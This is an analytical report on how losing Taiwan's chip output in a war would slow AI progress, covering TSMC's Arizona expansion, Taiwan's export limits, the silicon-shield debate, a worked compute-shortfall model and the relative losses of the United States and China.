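The 15-year forecast covers chips of every kind. It assumes that rebuilding would cost trillions of dollars, that Taiwan's engineers would be lost to the rest of the world, and that fabs in other countries would run short of Taiwanese materials. These problems would hurt production, but it's hard to see how they would reduce it to the level of the early 2000s. Most of the world's older chips come from outside Taiwan, and Intel and Samsung make advanced ones in large numbers. For production to fall that far, those fabs would also have to stop for many years because nobody could learn to make the missing inputs. The forecast also predates the Arizona fab, which showed that TSMC could reproduce its yields abroad. Its assumption about engineers is better supported, since TSMC has not yet started up a leading-edge fab without its engineers from Taiwan.

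Between these extremes, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* cites an expert's warning that a single well-placed missile could stop the supply of new iPhones for three years. That matches the time needed to build and start up a fab, which is how long Apple would wait if it had no other chipmaker. In practice, Apple would presumably get the first chips from Arizona, which is one reason AI companies might not get all of them.

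### What TSMC's leaders say about building abroad

Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987 and led it for decades, was the best-known sceptic of the American effort to expand chip production. In a Brookings Institution podcast in April 2022, he said making chips in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan, and called the effort an expensive exercise in futility. He added that if there were a war, the United States would have more than chips to worry about. At a ceremony in Phoenix in December 2022, he said that globalisation and free trade were almost dead. He sounded resigned to this and did not seem to have changed his mind about the American effort.

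Chang's judgement now looks wrong in one respect, since the Arizona fab works and TSMC keeps enlarging the site. TSMC can also easily afford the cost, though a weaker company might not be able to. Wendell Huang, its chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that overseas fabs would lower the company's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points that year and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years. The margin was 66.4% in the third quarter.

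Wei and Huang both attribute the expansion mainly to demand. *TSMC sees structural AI growth, expands Arizona capex* (Yang, 2026) reports that Huang expected demand for AI chips to stay strong for years. Wei gave the same reason in July 2026 and added that the investment would strengthen the supply chain, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) quotes his statement at the December ceremony about giving customers the "scaled capacity" they need.

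TSMC still plans to build about 70% of its new plants in Taiwan. In October 2026, as 张 reports, Wei said it would build 13 fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years and five or six abroad. In April 2025 he had said that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below would eventually be in Arizona, and the Arizona plan has since grown. He also said in October 2026 that TSMC was looking at sites in Texas and discussing Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk, but insisted that TSMC must run any plant it took part in. A cutoff late in the decade would therefore leave much more capacity abroad than one today, but it would also remove more capacity in Taiwan.

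### Taiwan's limit on what can leave

Taiwanese chipmakers' factories abroad lag behind those at home partly because of government policy. In April 2025 Taiwan's legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act to give the government firmer control over chipmakers' investments abroad. Officials first described the limit as "N−1", meaning that a fab abroad must be at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. By the end of 2025 they were describing a stricter version, "N−2", which requires a gap of at least two generations.

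How much the rule delays Arizona depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan in late 2025 and expects to start on A14, the next full generation, in 2028. When 3-nanometre production starts in Arizona in 2027, it will be one generation behind if A16 is only a variant of 2 nanometres, and two behind if A16 counts separately. TSMC would probably keep its newest process in Taiwan even without the rule. Huang told CNBC in January 2026 that the most advanced technology has to start there because researchers and factory staff need to work closely together at that stage. The rule already allows TSMC to run the processes used for Nvidia's current chips in Arizona, which limits its effect on AI.

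Taiwan and the United States disagree more openly about how much chipmaking should move to America. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that the two countries each make half of the chips America needs. Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice-premier, rejected the idea within days. In January 2026 the two governments agreed a trade and investment deal that includes $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring more of the supply chain to the United States. Lutnick then spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain, and in February Cheng called that impossible. TSMC's plans don't settle the dispute, because even a large share of the newest capacity could be only a small part of the whole supply chain.

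### Does the silicon shield protect Taiwan?

Taiwan's reluctance comes from the idea of a silicon shield, which the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book of that name. It holds that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island. China would hesitate to attack because war would disrupt a supply its own factories need, and the United States would be more willing to help because it needs that supply too. On this view, each fab TSMC opens in Arizona makes Taiwan a little less safe by reducing that dependence.

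China does depend on Taiwan's fabs, but it also refrained from invading during the decades before TSMC existed, so the fabs can't fully explain the peace since then. China's leaders might also accept a huge economic loss if they thought they were about to lose Taiwan permanently.

AI weakens the shield further because American export controls keep the best AI chips away from Chinese companies, so China would lose less than the United States if TSMC stopped making AI chips. Stratechery argues that if only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military lead, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. It therefore favours selling Nvidia's chips to China and letting Chinese companies order from TSMC, so that China has something to lose. Lawfare similarly argues that Chinese leaders might look for ways to slow American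 AI progress if they came to believe that the United States was close to a real breakthrough and that they could not keep up, though it says that whether they believe this now is debatable.

Selling more chips to China would restore some of its dependence, but it would also help China build the AI that the export controls are meant to delay. This is only worthwhile if chips strongly influence China's decision about war, and there is little public evidence that they do.

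American dependence on Taiwan's chips may not protect the island as intended either. Lutnick argued in 2025 that the United States could defend Taiwan more easily if it made half of its own chips, because otherwise it would lose its supply just when it had to fight. Critics of American involvement, such as McCallion, argue that dependence on the chips pushes the United States towards a war that would itself stop the supply. Both arguments support building fabs elsewhere. Taiwan's counterargument is that a less dependent United States might not defend it at all.

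A new fab takes years to open, so the United States will remain dependent on Taiwan for most of this decade whichever side is right. If China wanted to slow American AI by attacking TSMC, it would have a reason to act before Arizona's new fabs and packaging plants open, when an attack would do the most harm.

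## How much AI progress would slow, and in which country more

AI models become more capable partly because developers use more compute and partly because they find methods that use compute more efficiently. Losing Taiwan's chip output would directly stop only the growth in compute, so the delay to AI progress would depend on how fast methods have been improving and whether they would keep improving with few new chips.

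*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a starting estimate of that speed. It puts the results of many AI tests on one scale, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared. According to Epoch AI's article of the same name, developers each year need about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same level of ability, an improvement researchers call algorithmic efficiency.

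### A worked example

This calculation is the report's own illustration, not a published forecast. Suppose the world's installed AI compute is 1 on the day of the cutoff. Without a cutoff, it would keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, and reach 6.25 after two years. At that growth rate, new chips are adding 0.92 a year (the natural logarithm of 2.5) when the cutoff starts. If a share f of this supply survives and then stays flat, installed compute after t years is 1 + 0.92 × f × t.

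With f at 10%, the stock after two years is 1.18, so the compute shortfall is 6.25 divided by 1.18, or 5.3. Normally, compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, together equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute. If efficiency kept rising as usual, a shortfall of 5.3 would delay AI by ln(5.3)/ln(15) = 0.61 years, or about seven months. If methods stopped improving at the cutoff, AI would hardly advance, and after two years it would be almost two years behind.

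| Length of cutoff | Share of supply that survives | Compute shortfall | Delay if methods keep improving | Delay if methods stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 10% | 5.3 | 7 months | 23 months |
| Two years | 30% | 4.0 | 6 months | 22 months |
| Five years | 10% | 67 | 19 months | 4.9 years |
| Five years | 30% | 41 | 16 months | 4.7 years |

In the two-year case, tripling the surviving supply to 30% shortens the delay by only about a month, because that supply is still small compared with the growth that has stopped. The delay depends far more on what happens to methods.

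The delay would persist after chip supplies resumed. If sales restarted at their old level and again grew 2.5-fold a year, the world would stay about two years behind on compute, and AI would end up about eight months behind. To close the gap, sales would have to grow faster than they did before the cutoff.

The five-year rows are much less believable than the two-year ones. They assume compute would otherwise have grown almost a hundredfold, though there might not have been enough electricity, memory or money for that. They also assume nobody opens a new fab. With the replacement rates estimated earlier, the stock would reach roughly four to eight times its original size after five years, and the delay would be 11 to 14 months if methods kept improving. Better chip designs would shorten that a little. The model also leaves out wear, which would make the delay longer. If a tenth of installed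 chips failed each year, a surviving supply of 10% would only replace them.

The sixfold figure is uncertain too. Older work put the gain at about threefold a year, which would raise the seven-month delay to ten months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold, which would cut the delay to four or five months. But it measures how much less compute developers need each year to match a level of ability that someone has already reached. Going beyond that level is probably harder, so the estimate is too optimistic for this purpose.

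### Would methods keep improving without new chips?

In December 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which discusses how AI companies could measure progress to limit its pace. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in AI's abilities in recent years, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

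These statements are consistent if we distinguish training a model from the research behind it. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the strongest models may have used more. About 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a month, and the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year. A cutoff would therefore leave plenty of chips for training runs of this size. But labs also need compute to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and a shortage would hurt that work.

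Reinforcement learning shows how hard it is to separate methods from compute. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, according to 凤凰网, yet their scores on Anthropic's overall index of ability rose from 130 to 140.5. Improvements in later training presumably explain most of the rise. That training also used compute, even though the progress seems not to have required a bigger model.

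*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most pessimistic careful analysis. It studies the time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only as fast as compute for experiments allows. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

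Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used the same methods but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute as predicted across about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest amounts. They don't consider this decisive, and it is little evidence of whether better methods require more compute. When they applied their model to a slowdown in OpenAI's own projected spending, it projected that AI would reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

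Their rule gives a delay of about 22 months for the two-year cutoff above. This is probably too long. The rule assumes that research adjusts to a new rate of compute growth within months, which is reasonable while compute is growing fast. But after a cutoff, labs would still have as many chips for experiments as the day before, so methods would keep improving at first, then improve more slowly as the easier ideas ran out. The model also leaves out any gain from adding researchers, human or AI.

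Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, counting only compute used for research. With 5.3 times less compute than expected and the same labour, methods would improve at a little under half their normal speed. Over the two years, the total delay would be about 12 months if 10% of supply survives and 10 months if 30% does. In the five-year case with new fabs opening, it would be two and a half to three years. These figures assume that labour grows as it would have without the cutoff, so they are too low if AI agents, which also need chips, do much of the research.

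Some methods also work only at large scale. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale. Other improvements that depend on scale did little for small models or made them worse. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger.

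Labs with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding methods that work at today's scale, but they would miss those that help only at a larger scale. Davidson expects this to slow progress only slightly, based on a guess about how companies measure their gains. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress under a shortage. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained that model with only 2.8 million hours of chip time, using weakened Nvidia chips made for export. But DeepSeek could also learn from work that others had done with more compute, whereas after a cutoff everyone would be short of chips.

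For a two-year cutoff, then, a delay of about a year seems more likely than either seven months or two years.

### What labs could do with the chips they have

Labs could move chips from serving customers to research, but the gain would be limited. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of an AI company's compute, with 64% going to research on making AI more capable and 19% to serving customers. Moving the whole 19% to research would give researchers 1.3 times as much compute, enough to recover about five weeks of the delay in the worked example, but it would also end the company's sales.

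A leading lab would gain more by taking over other companies' chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and they use or rent out much of it for things other than frontier research. A LessWrong post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, assumes that the American government might give the leading lab its rivals' chips, multiplying its compute by 2.5, which is equal to a full year of normal growth. The best AI model could then be delayed less than AI in general, while smaller labs and ordinary users would have too little compute.

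A useful comparison is Larsen and Dean's proposal that labs deliberately slow down by capping research on AI capabilities at 15% of their compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that might follow once AI can improve itself. Cutting that research's share of compute from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction, close to the shortfall after a two-year cutoff. But the cap would take effect immediately, while a cutoff's shortfall would build up gradually. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in the details.

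A war would also reduce the money available for AI. With the world economy in a deep slump, investors might stop funding AI companies that lose money. This could matter less at first, because there would be few new chips to buy and owners of existing chips could probably charge more for using them. The damage would come later if companies cancelled fabs, power plants and data centres that they needed for the recovery. Governments at war might pay for some of these, but they would have many other expenses.

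### What forecasters expect

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters have mostly ignored this risk. Forecasts that include a conflict over Taiwan tend to make AI the cause. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China considers an invasion or blockade only in response to America's lead in compute. In another scenario the post mentions, China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. But China wanted Taiwan long before language models existed, so a war could easily start before either government takes advanced AI seriously.

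The post cites prices on Manifold, a prediction market, that implied a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. These prices date from before mid-2026, and the author thought 22% was a bit high and bet against it. The author also concedes that the argument matters less to people who expect superhuman AI to be well on the way before 2030. Still, a forecaster who gives war even a 10% chance should say whether the forecast allows for it. If a two-year cutoff delays AI progress by about a year, a 10% chance of war moves the average forecast by only about a month, but it makes late dates noticeably more likely.

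Some forecasters expect a delay of several years, based on how long it would take to replace the lost chips. Sceptics reply that Nvidia could turn to Samsung. The forecasters fairly respond that AI companies may already be filling Samsung's fabs by the 2030s, leaving no spare capacity. Their case is weaker when it treats the time needed to replace the chips as the delay to AI, because the two are close only if AI methods nearly stop improving.

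Epoch AI's overview of its work on the geopolitics of AI lists no estimate of how long a cutoff of Taiwan's chips would delay AI progress. The closest result it lists compares the exposure of the American and Chinese economies.

### Which country would lose more

The United States would lose more compute than China, because it has been getting most of the new chips. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. Chmura, an economic consultancy, put Taiwan's share of American GPU imports at 94% in January 2026.

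China makes few AI chips of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia will sell the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output depends partly on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and another 750,000 will use slower memory that China can make. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output.

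A cutoff would narrow Nvidia's lead over Huawei because Nvidia would lose most of its production. If a tenth of the 2026 supply survived, companies outside China would get about 2.5 million H100-equivalents a year, only a few times Huawei's output. In the first months, before packaging plants outside Taiwan expanded, Huawei might be the world's largest maker of new AI chips.

The United States would still have far more AI chips installed than China. If about 40 million H100-equivalents are installed worldwide at the end of 2026, Epoch's figures for each country's share imply 29 million in the United States and 4 million in China. If the United States then added 5 million over two years and China added 2 million, the ratio would fall from about seven to one to between five and six to one.

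The two countries' delays would also differ little. Huawei's output is a little over a quarter of what China would need to keep its stock of compute growing 2.5-fold a year, so China is close to the 30% row of the worked example and America to the 10% row. China's delay would be about a month shorter than America's, or two months shorter if methods depend partly on compute. Export controls have probably kept China's compute from growing that fast, in which case it has less growth to lose.

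The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* says most observers measure America's lead over China in months, though its true size is hard to judge. Losing a month or two relative to China would narrow such a lead without erasing it, which could matter in a close race. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would also have fewer new American models to learn from.

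*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates an invasion that hurts the United States much more than China. In one version, where China also steals an advanced American model, the American lead shrinks to three months. But in the code, the leading Chinese lab's compute still grows fivefold each year after the invasion. The post says both countries would be left with domestic chips, and Huawei couldn't support that growth.

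Huawei's chips are also less useful than their speed suggests, because it is hard to train models on them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Many have got them illegally. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. A cutoff would remove most of that supply too.

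A war could damage chipmaking in either country. American forces might bomb Chinese fabs, though *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives the fabs a good chance of surviving if the war isn't mainly about AI. American fabs depend partly on China. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, and that the country has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips.

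In peacetime, TSMC is an American advantage. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* argues that compute will decide the AI race and counts TSMC as part of the US sphere of influence because the company depends on equipment from America and its allies. The Council on Foreign Relations article shows the risk of relying on this advantage. Nvidia's new Rubin system has 150 supply partners in Taiwan, and OpenAI had TSMC make its first chip, Jalapeño. China is considering a rule that would stop its companies from having advanced chips made abroad. The article concludes that the AI race has increased Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wants unification regardless of chips.

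For the economy as a whole, the comparison is reversed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips into the products that contain them using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, and then modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a wider economic separation. China is probably more exposed because its factories put chips into a large share of the world's phones, computers and appliances. In Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, China's GDP also falls nearly three times as far as America's, though the lack of chips is only part of the reason.

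One country's greater exposure to a loss of Taiwan's chips doesn't necessarily give the other an advantage. In RAND's exercise with American officials and companies, the United States never gained one from the disruption, whether China took Taiwan peacefully or by force.
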